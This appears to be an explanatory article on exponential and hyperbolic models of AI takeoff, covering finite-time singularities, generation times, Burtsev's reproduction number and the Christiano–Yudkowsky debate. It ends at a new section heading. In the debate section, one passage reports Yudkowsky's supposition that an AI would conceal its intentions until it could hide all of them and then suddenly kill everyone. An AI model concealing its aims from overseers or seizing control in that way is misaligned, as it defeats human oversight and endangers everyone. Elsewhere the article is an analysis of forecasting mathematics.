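# Fast takeoff or gradual exponential growth: hyperbolic and exponential models of AI progress

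## Exponential and hyperbolic growth, and how the dispute arose

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly for more than a decade, and many researchers expect the improvement to continue but disagree about the form it will take. Some expect exponential growth, in which AI capability doubles at a regular interval for years. Others expect AI to take over an increasing share of the research that improves AI, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The simplest model of that process is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time.

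The disagreement belongs to a wider debate about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Participants call a takeoff fast or slow according to how long it lasts. The mistaken assumption that "slow" means exponential and "fast" means hyperbolic has caused a good deal of trouble.

### One equation for both curves

Let A stand for some measure of AI ability and dA/dt for the rate at which it rises. If better AI helps to build better AI, the rate depends on A itself. The usual model makes it proportional to a power of A:

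dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the pace. The growth exponent p determines how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains. Economists often model the growth of technology with equations of this form, and the philosopher Toby Ord starts from one in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that build better successors.

Take p = 1 first. Twice the ability then means twice the rate of increase, and the solution, starting from A₀ at time zero, is

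A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

This is exponential growth, the same way money grows at a fixed rate of interest. The percentage growth rate stays at k, so each doubling takes ln 2 / k, however large A is.

With p = 2, twice the ability means four times the rate of increase. Dividing both sides by A² and integrating gives

1/A(t) = 1/A₀ − kt

The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t* = 1/(kA₀). As 1/A approaches zero, A grows without limit. Rearranging the solution gives A(t) = 1/(k(t* − t)), a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote at t*. Mathematicians call t* a finite-time singularity.

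The same steps work for any p above 1. It is now A^(−(p−1)) that falls in a straight line, at the rate (p − 1)k, and it reaches zero at

t* = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1))

So even a p slightly above 1 produces a singularity, though a later one. If p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. With p = 1/2, for example, A grows with the square of time.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and its initial growth rate is ln 2, about 69 percent, a year. If p = 1, it doubles every year and has grown 1,024-fold after ten years. If p = 2, the first doubling takes about 0.72 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The quantity has grown 1,024-fold after about 1.44 years, and its tenth doubling takes roughly half a day. With the same start, values of p between 1 and 2 give results in between.

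| Growth exponent p | Length of each doubling compared with the previous one | Years to grow 1,024-fold | Singularity date t*, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | none |
| 1.1 | 93% | 7.213 | 14.427 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 2.795 | 2.885 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.441 | 1.443 |

In the row for p = 1.1, the first three doublings take 2.7 years, against exactly three on the exponential. Anyone with a few years of noisy measurements would struggle to tell the two curves apart, even though only the p = 1.1 curve has a singularity, in its fifteenth year.

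### What a singularity in a model means

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes AI capability will become infinite. People who use hyperbolic models claim only that a hyperbola fits a substantial part of the rise better than an equally simple alternative, such as an exponential. Exponential models also fit only part of a curve. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of food, so their full growth curve is S-shaped, but an exponential still describes the early part well.

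Most of a hyperbola's growth happens in very little time. In the p = 2 example, half of the ten doublings happen in the last sixteen days. A hyperbolic model could therefore hold for only a short period and still describe an enormous change in capability. The date t* is best read as the date before which the model must stop holding, because some limit that the equation leaves out, such as the time it takes to run an experiment or build a chip, will take over.

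The meaning of "singularity" has also broadened. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, notes that people now use the word for the outcome of any rapid takeoff, even one on an exponential curve, which has no mathematical singularity. Growth can also fall between exponential and hyperbolic. If dA/dt is proportional to A log A, doubling times keep shrinking but A stays finite on every date. Ord reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise talk of "the Singularity", thought this form more plausible than a hyperbola because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. The wider term "super-exponential" covers any growth with a shrinking doubling time, whether or not the curve reaches infinity.

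### What the curves measure

This mathematics doesn't specify what A measures. The choice matters because the same progress can look exponential on one scale and hyperbolic on another. Three measures are common.

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer doubles a model's training computation and also finds a method that needs only a third as much computation for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold. The measure suits mathematical models because it combines hardware and research progress in one quantity that can double any number of times. However, it measures only the inputs to a system and doesn't show how much capability they produce.

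The time horizon measures the output of AI systems. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a large set of mainly software tasks to skilled humans and to AI systems, and records how long the humans who succeed take. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the human task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this as the time for which a model can work by itself. A January 2026 note by one of the method's main developers (METR, 2026) describes it instead as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace. A task that takes humans two hours counts as two hours even if a model finishes it in five minutes. The same month, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, because a set of mostly short tasks cannot measure systems that succeed at nearly all of them.

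METR's original paper, in an appendix that *Review: measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* quotes, considers an AI that can do every task a human expert can do, at some given success rate. Its time horizon at that success rate is infinite, since no human task is too long for it. If anyone builds such a system, the time horizon will have reached infinity on a particular date, even though the system's ability is still finite. A time horizon that curves upward is therefore weaker evidence of an explosion than it looks, because it may only mean that AI is approaching human generality on this kind of task.

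The third measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, into a single score. Epoch estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Like temperature in Celsius, the scale has no natural zero, so doubling times are meaningless for the ECI, but one can still ask whether the number of points gained each year is rising.

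### From Good's argument to the takeoff debate

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the underlying idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. In the passage that Ord quotes, Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

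Good's argument describes a feedback loop but does not specify the shape of the growth it produces. If every machine takes a year to build a successor that is 50 percent better, growth is exponential. If each round also takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, growth is hyperbolic. If the gains shrink from round to round, progress may level off. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, was the first to discuss hyperbolic growth through AI self-improvement, in 1985, according to *From AGI to ASI*. His work drew little attention in the later debate.

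That debate took its modern form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected gradual progress over decades through many inventions by many people, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky thought AI might reach superintelligence in anywhere from hours to a few years. Their posts later became a book.

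The AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side with a 2018 essay called "Takeoff Speeds". He defined slow takeoff in a way that could be checked, as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He added that an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year one. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so a slow takeoff in this sense would be an unprecedented economic upheaval. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

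His main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would already have nearly as large an effect on the world. Most technologies have developed that way. He thinks self-improvement will too, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in September 2021. In the transcript of his discussion with Christiano, he grants that precursors will exist but denies that they will matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, he argues, the pile was almost critical but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, their first powered aeroplane, but he says those were not machines that did the same thing 80 percent slower. He adds that regulators would keep moderately capable AI out of much of the economy,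 and that an AI able to hide most of its intentions would wait until it could hide all of them. His central expectation is that the economy grows by about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case the four-year doubling never happens.

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed chimpanzees at length, because human brains are close to chimpanzee brains in design, yet humans build nuclear reactors and chimpanzees have made no partial progress toward one. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so an easy improvement in those abilities could go unused for millions of years, whereas AI companies constantly look for useful improvements and would find an easy one early. Yudkowsky replies that natural selection for chipping flint and outwitting neighbours still produced a brain that could do nuclear physics. The case therefore shows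 that a small change in design can produce very broad ability. We can infer much less from it about how often such a change stays hidden from engineers who are searching for it, which is what Christiano's reply depends on.

### Shape and speed are separate

Neither man was defending exponential growth. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Christiano describes AI as another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth that the world is already going through. One of his reasons is that world output over the very long run looks roughly hyperbolic. Many readers have nonetheless understood him to mean exponential growth, and the Astral Codex Ten essay glosses slow takeoff as a "gradual exponential curve". Christiano's short essay *Hyperbolic growth* sketches a possible future in which successive doublings of world output take 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years, the last ending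 in June 2043. If the doubling times kept halving, the singularity would follow about six months later.

That future counts as a slow takeoff under his definition, and so does a pure hyperbola. With p = 2, the four-year doubling runs from eight to four years before t*, and the one-year doubling runs from two years to one year before t*, so the first ends two years before the second begins. The same calculation shows a slow takeoff for every p above 1 and up to 3, provided growth starts slowly enough for a four-year doubling to occur.

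Exponential growth can also produce a fast takeoff. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output grows by a constant factor every year. A comment under the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* calculates how large that factor must be for the takeoff to be fast. If AI output triples each year, total output first doubles within one year as AI goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. In the four years before that, AI output rises from almost nothing to 100 percent of human output, which, together with ordinary human growth, just doubles the total. Tripling is therefore about the dividing line between a slow and a fast takeoff. If AI output quadruples each year, which is still exponential growth, total output rises by only about half in the four years before the first one-year doubling, or somewhat more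 with human growth, and the takeoff is fast.

*Why AI may not foom*, an older essay on exponential self-improvement, similarly points out that much depends on whether an AI's intelligence doubles in minutes or in years. Tom Davidson, who models takeoff, measures its speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. This measure does not refer to world output. His best guess in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* is that training the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, or a little over thirteen doublings. With steady exponential growth, that increase takes about thirteen years if effective compute doubles every year, and just over three if it doubles every three months. Davidson himself expects it to take about three years. *Davidson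 on takeoff speeds* compares this takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

A takeoff's smoothness, duration and calendar date are also separate questions. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that "slow" leads people to expect a late arrival. A smooth takeoff might well arrive earlier than a sharp one, because AI would help with AI research all along rather than only near the end. A commenter on the post adds that a takeoff could be both distant and short. If transformative AI needs an enormous amount of computation and superintelligence needs only about three times as much, both may be decades away but arrive a year apart.

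Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that AI could put the future beyond human control well before economic growth picks up. If he is right, a takeoff could meet Christiano's output-based test only after humans had lost that control. That is a reason to track measures of AI capability alongside output. The distinction between the shape of growth and its speed holds whichever measure is used.

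### Four expectations about the curve

Yudkowsky expects AI's measured effect on the world to stay near its old trend until some system crosses a threshold, then jump suddenly. The underlying capabilities could still improve smoothly. The Astral Codex Ten essay imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 yields a minor paper, and the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. Someone who expects such a jump will give little weight to even long, steady trends, because they may not change before it happens.

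Christiano expects growth to be continuous and hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The shortening should be visible in data before growth is fastest. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls this "continuous, but fast", meaning that a single growth process runs throughout.

Under long exponential growth, the doubling time stays steady, perhaps because new ideas get harder to find about as quickly as better AI makes finding them easier, or because money and chips keep growing at a steady rate. Yudkowsky's objection, framed as an argument with Kurzweil over Moore's law, is probably the best short case for expecting the doubling time to shrink. Transistor density once doubled about every year and a half, as fast as human engineers could manage. If the engineers' minds ran a million times faster, the next doubling would naively take 47 seconds. But factories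 and experiments would not run a million times faster, and they would soon limit the pace. How much of AI progress depends on thinking, and how much on things that thinking cannot speed up, is an empirical question.

Finally, growth may be exponential for a time and then level off into an S-curve, with doubling times lengthening as an input runs short or a ceiling gets close. Hyperbolic growth must eventually end too, so a belief in limits does not by itself favour this position over Christiano's. The important question is how far above human ability the limits lie. A ceiling at a thousand times the starting level would stop the p = 2 curve in the example above after 1.44 years, by which time it would have doubled nearly ten times.

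## The mathematics of feedback: what a finite-time singularity requires

Economic models of AI research usually take the form dA/dt = kA^p, in which every growth exponent p above 1 leads to infinity on a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord shows that growth faster than exponential does not always lead to a singularity. It does in these models because they assume that the rate of progress follows a power of A and that improvement is continuous, with no time lost between finding an advance and using it. Ord relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

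### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Let the rate of progress be any function of ability, so that dA/dt = f(A). At ability A, a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb, from the starting level A₀ to infinity, gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

A reaches infinity at t* if this total is finite, and otherwise never does. Ord calls a finite total the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero at every level of A, because otherwise progress would stop partway.

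For f(A) = A² the integral comes to 1/A₀, which is the singularity date of the hyperbola with p = 2 and k = 1. For f(A) = A it is the logarithm of A, which rises without limit, so an exponential never reaches infinity. The form that Kurzweil preferred lies between them:

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A, which keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so the blow-up condition fails. The solution is a double exponential, A(t) = A₀^(e^t). Starting from 2.7, A is about 15 after one unit of time, 1,540 after two and 460 million after three. A is still finite after ten units, though it has more than nine thousand digits.

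The roboticist Hans Moravec had explored the same question in a short note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He starts from the power law, where any exponent above 1 gives a singularity. He then tries x(1 + log x), which gives a double exponential and no singularity, but squaring the factor in brackets restores the singularity. If he instead adds a further logarithmic factor, he gets a triple exponential, also without a singularity, and raising the last factor to a slightly higher power again restores it.

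| Rate of progress f(A) | A grows roughly like | Finite-time singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | no |
| A | e^t | no |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | no |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | yes |

The last three rows show that a curve can reach infinity in finite time without being a hyperbola. When f(A) = e^A, ability lags behind every hyperbola until the very end. When f(A) = A (log A)², it grows faster than any hyperbola, although less of the growth happens in the final moment.

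Ord offers one way AI research could follow A log A. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers benefit a little from one another's ideas. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil had defended the formula in the same way. Ord still regards the zone between exponential and singular growth as narrow, since duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could push growth out of it. He would consider the zone a minor point if AI improved continuously.

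### Improvement in steps

A differential equation assumes that an advance starts to speed up research the instant it is discovered. In practice, someone has to build it into a system, then train, test and deploy that system. Ord compares this with the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps, one per trip. Steps that short hardly matter to a listener, but in AI research one trip round the loop, the generation time, can take months or years.

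Let Aₙ be ability after n trips. The stepwise version of the growth equation is

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If f(A) = A² again, ability starts at 1 and each trip takes a year, the continuous equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. The stepwise equation gives 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the years that follow. This growth is double-exponential, but ability is finite on every date because only finitely many trips fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any f, since a larger f makes each step bigger but doesn't increase the number of steps in a year.

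Laboratories run many projects at once, so improvements arrive continually rather than in separate rounds. Ord models this with a delay equation, in which the current rate of progress depends on AI's ability a time T earlier. A fixed delay also rules out a singularity. During any period of length T, the rate of progress depends only on levels of ability reached before the period began, which were finite. Ability is therefore still finite when the period ends, and the same reasoning applies to each later period.

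Doubling times can shrink towards zero without producing a finite-time singularity if the generation time stays fixed. In the yearly example above, the generation time stays at one year while the average doubling time falls from 1 year in the first year to about 0.63, 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09 years in the following ones. Because the doubling time roughly halves each year, any finite period contains only finitely many doublings. In the hyperbola with p = 2, it halves with each doubling, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. A plot of doubling times alone could lead a reader to mistake one pattern for the other.

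Infinitely many trips can fit into a finite time only if the trips get shorter fast enough. Suppose the nth trip takes 1/n of a year. AI then completes about 12,000 trips in the first ten years, but it never completes infinitely many, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. If the nth trip takes 1/n² of a year instead, infinitely many trips take about 1.64 years in total. The same dividing line separates A log A from A (log A)².

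Ord proves that ability has a finite-time singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in ability add up to infinity. He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition. Without the Zeno condition, AI completes only finitely many trips around the feedback loop by any date, and without the boundlessness condition, ability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many trips. When both conditions hold, ability passes every finite level before the total generation time has elapsed.

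Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, an AI with ability A multiplies its ability by 2^A on every trip around the feedback loop, and the nth trip takes 1/n of a year. Starting from 1, its ability rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in a little over two years, but there is no singularity. In the second, an AI adds 1/n to its ability on the nth trip, which takes 1/n^1.01 years. The trips take about 100.6 years in total, so its ability reaches infinity in that time. After fifty years, though, it has risen only from 1 to about 70. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much ability grows in the first few decades.

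### Machines that speed up their own design

The oldest example easily meets both conditions. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals, and Ord asks what would happen if AI researchers running on those computers took over the work of sustaining the doublings. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next ones take 1 year, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and infinitely many are complete by the end of year four.

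Ord takes this from Ray Solomonoff but simplifies it. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, lets the number of AI researchers grow, and he counts the money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, including machines, with c = 1 for the human community alone. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI researchers:

dc/dt = Rx

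d(ln x)/dt = ac

Spending adds researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper. He sets a so that a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term eventually makes growth hyperbolic for any positive level of spending. If R = 1, which is enough spending to match the human community in one year at the starting price, c reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half. Cutting spending a hundredfold increases the time to the singularity less than fivefold, because most of the later growth comes from cheaper computing.

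Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down. He identified their weak point as the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, because past progress had needed radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and nobody could be sure of the next one. He still expected a scientific community at least a hundred times as productive within those eleven years.

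A second weak point is the assumption that everything in the loop, including factories, speeds up along with the researchers. Ten thousand extra researchers may find a better chip design sooner, but a factory still needs time to make the chip. Solomonoff's equations contain no generation time, so they cannot show whether it shrinks. Ord's theorem makes both the shrinking and this assumption explicit.

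Moravec found that a finite-time singularity requires little acceleration. His earlier model, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), lets W be the world's knowledge and V be computer speed, and assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e^W. If humans work at a steady pace, W rises steadily and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the work instead, at a pace proportional to their speed, V follows a hyperbola. Moravec remarks that one might mistake it for an exponential partway up.

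He considered V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and looked for the weakest dependence of speed on knowledge that would still produce a singularity. If speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is only exponential. If speed is proportional to the square of knowledge, a singularity occurs, which surprised him. In terms of generations, a singularity occurs if the machines of generation n are n² times as fast as the first, but not if they are only n times as fast. If the first generation takes two years, the infinitely many generations in the n² case take about 3.3 years in total.

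### From human speed to machine speed

No real generation time can fall to zero. Ord lists loops of very different lengths. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. Rewriting a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, can take seconds. But an unchanged model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold will probably run out of useful changes too soon to produce an explosion, so sustained progress needs the slower loops as well.

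That some floor exists is close to certain. How far below today's months it lies is unknown, and Ord's argument gives no estimate. He does work out what a floor would do. If each trip improves ability by a fixed percentage, growth passes through four phases:

1. Human researchers set the pace, and growth is exponential.
2. AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls, and growth is super-exponential.
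3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again, at machine speed.
4. Ability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

To illustrate the middle phases, suppose each trip raises ability by 50 percent. The first trip takes a year, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. With no floor on trip time, ability becomes infinite after ten years. With a floor of one month, trips stop getting shorter after about 9.2 years, when ability is about 17,000 times its starting level. Growth is then exponential, by a factor of about 130 a year. At ten years, when the model without a floor reaches infinity, ability in the model with a floor is about 650,000 times its starting level.

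A floor on generation time removes the singularity but still allows very fast growth. The height of the floor matters much more than whether one exists. If AI in the same example could never cut the generation time below six months, growth would settle at a factor of 2.25 a year.

The ceiling in phase four could also be at very different heights. Ord mentions the limits of intelligence itself, the energy one star supplies, silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. An explosion that exhausts one method of building AI might stop well short of what physics allows. He warns against picturing the resulting AI as all-knowing.

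### When gains start to multiply

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences asks when improvements in AI research begin to amplify themselves. This point comes earlier on the curve than any approach to infinite ability. Burtsev measures progress by the fall in the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. His variable x is the logarithm of the factor by which this cost has fallen, so a steady rise in x means an exponential fall in cost.

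Two quantities compete in his model. The recursive gain, g, is how strongly a rise in x increases the productivity of later research. It counts only gains that survive testing, integration and training and end up in a successor system. An AI that works alone but produces results nobody can use contributes little, while AI in a human team that checks and adopts its results efficiently may contribute a lot. The hardening rate, σ, is how fast further progress gets more difficult. Their ratio is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

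R = g/σ

Above 1, a small extra gain leads to larger gains later. Below 1, its effects fade.

If g and σ are constant and improvements take effect immediately, the factor by which costs have fallen obeys dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + g − σ. R > 1 is then equivalent to p > 1, and growth is hyperbolic. Burtsev adds a delay, equivalent to a generation time, before each improvement feeds back into research. As long as this delay stays fixed, there is no singularity.

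The delay also sets a speed limit. Each trip multiplies an extra gain by R at most, and no trip takes less time than the delay, so the growth rate of the gain cannot exceed

ln(R)/delay

If R = 2 and the delay is six months, an extra gain doubles every six months at best, no matter how many chips and researchers a laboratory adds. The laboratory can speed this up only by shortening the delay or raising R.

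Well below that limit, the pace of amplification depends mostly on how much research is going on. With R = 1.1, a half-year delay, and the initial research pace and hardening rate from Burtsev's reference case, an extra gain takes almost ninety years to double. Nobody could spot amplification that slow on a chart of benchmark scores. With unlimited research effort and the same R, the gain doubles in under four years.

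Conversely, more money, chips or staff can produce very rapid progress while R stays below 1, because in the model they speed up the hardening along with the feedback. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Detecting self-amplification would require measuring the gain and the hardening over successive generations of AI.

R may not stay above 1, either. As easy improvements run out, σ rises and the amplification ends, unless a new method makes further improvement possible. Burtsev simulates this with a fixed limit on x. He marks one arbitrary point on the scale as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a higher one as superintelligence, sets the delay at six months, and varies only the strength of the recursive gain. The peak values of R below follow from his formulas.

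| Scenario | Peak R | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These figures are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts and the gains to show different behaviour, and nobody has measured the gains directly. Feedback too weak to amplify itself takes almost twenty years off the second stage. In the weak-amplification case, R drops back below 1 well before AGI, but the early acceleration still cuts the time to AGI by about half. Stronger feedback shortens the second stage far more than the first, so people who roughly agree about when AGI will arrive can still disagree enormously about what follows.

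Laboratories can also amplify improvements together when none of them can do so alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each also picks up gains from the other with strength 0.4. An improvement shared equally between them then has a reproduction number of 1.1. Burtsev compares an open ecosystem working at 80 percent of the reference effort with rival blocs that work at 120 percent and share less. The rival blocs reach AGI about nine months earlier, but the open ecosystem takes 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, while the blocs take 4.5. Effort and feedback therefore have separate effects, and spending measures only effort.

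### The same progress on different scales

All these equations treat ability as a number, so someone has to choose a scale for it. In chess, that choice determines whether progress looks linear or exponential. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, for which the ratio between two players' strengths is the odds that one beats the other. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies those odds by ten. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, so writers often describe their progress as linear. Ord points out that it could equally well be called exponential, because the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow by a roughly constant factor each year.

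Taking a logarithm can therefore turn exponential growth into linear growth, and double-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth. It does not remove a singularity, because when a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does so on the same date. The logarithm of the hyperbola 1/(t* − t), for example, is −log(t* − t), the slowest of the singular curves in the table above. So whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale used to measure it, while whether it reaches infinity on a finite date is the same on many scales.

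A finite-time singularity can appear on one measure of a system and not on another. Engineers often rate a system by its mean time between failures. Suppose an AI fails 0.10 times per hour of work, and developers cut that figure by 0.02 every year. The mean time between failures rises from 10 hours to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and becomes infinite in year five. That is an exact hyperbola, but nothing explosive has happened. The failure rate fell linearly, and the system's reliability reached 100 percent.

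Ord calls the infinite time between failures a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the coordinates and not from the thing they describe. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at its edge, and physicists needed decades to recognize it as one. He thinks METR's time horizon could have the same problem. Even effective compute might go to infinity without AI becoming better than humans at everything, because current training works best where a computer can check the answers. Such measures are also unlikely to drive an explosion, because a system that works longer without a mistake doesn't necessarily complete each research cycle any faster.

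### Thorstad's objection from sublinear growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion assume far too much about growth. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans through sustained, accelerating growth. One of his examples is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

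In Bostrom's model, the rate of progress is design effort divided by "recalcitrance", a system's resistance to improvement. If steady human effort has doubled AI's ability, A, every 18 months, recalcitrance must have fallen in inverse proportion to A. Once the AI also contributes effort in proportion to A, the rate of progress includes a term in A², which leads to a singularity. If human and machine effort are equal at the start, the singularity arrives after 18 months, matching Bostrom's figure.

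Thorstad disputes the premise, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper. He argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware capacity, so recalcitrance has been rising. His evidence comes from a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in hardware produced only linear gains in performance. The *Summary* reports that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers in 2022 would have been 33 million times as intelligent as those in 1972.

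For chess, at least, the result depends on the scale used to measure performance. Doubling the odds corresponds to about 120 Elo points. If doubling the hardware adds more than 120 points, performance grows faster than hardware when measured by odds, but slower when measured by Elo. The result for weather prediction is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, because a forecast's accuracy matters in its own right.

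A singularity is possible even if the return on hardware is truly logarithmic. In Moravec's 1999 model, V = e^W, so knowledge (W) rises only as the logarithm of computer speed (V). While humans do the research, computer speed grows exponentially and knowledge grows linearly, which is the pattern Thompson and colleagues found. When computers do the research, its pace depends on V, and this produces a singularity. If the pace depended on W instead, knowledge would grow exponentially and computer speed would grow as a double exponential, without a singularity.

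The disagreement is therefore about what research speed depends on. Twice the hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, or run them twice as fast, even if they are no cleverer. That favours V, to the extent that extra researchers can divide up the work. Thorstad can fairly reply that he was disputing a claim about intelligence, and a larger workforce is not a more intelligent one. Ord similarly concedes that models based on efficiency describe an explosion of labour.

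Thorstad's opponents also have a problem with scale. "A thousand times more intelligent than a human" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the units, which Thorstad asks them to do. His argument seriously weakens Bostrom's 18-month figure, which treats progress in computing as if it were progress in intelligence. It is much less effective against models in which computing power itself feeds back into research.

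### Why no finite measurement can settle it

Ord shows that researchers cannot determine whether a singularity lies ahead by measuring f(A), the rate of progress at ability level A. Even if their measurements were perfect up to the highest level any AI has reached, the curve above that level might continue like A², which produces a singularity, or like A log A, which does not. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) all the way to infinity, and faster progress at higher levels can offset slow progress over one stretch. Measurement cannot settle the Zeno condition either, because any finite list of generation times could begin a series that converges or one that doesn't.

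Ord gives an example with growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and so stays finite at every date. Many readers of the economic literature would mistake those first three months for the start of a hyperbola.

People therefore have to assume a form for f(A), the rate of progress at ability A, before they can use measurements to infer whether a singularity will occur, and near the boundary even that may not be enough. The usual statistic is the elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when ability rises by 1 percent. Under a power law, A^p, the elasticity is p, so a value of 1.1 implies a singularity. But A log A, which produces no singularity, also has an elasticity of 1.1 when A is about 22,000, and its elasticity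 is still 1.08 after a further tenfold increase in ability. Real measurements of AI are much too noisy to separate the two. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He also suggests tracking how the elasticity changes and how far the generation time can fall.

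## Long-run population and economic growth as evidence

Estimates of human population and economic output go back thousands of years and are the longest series to which anyone has fitted a hyperbola. People who expect AI to cause explosive growth often cite them, because growth appears to have sped up for most of history and might do so again. The best-known forecast from such a series was for an exact date, Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

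### A forecast with a date

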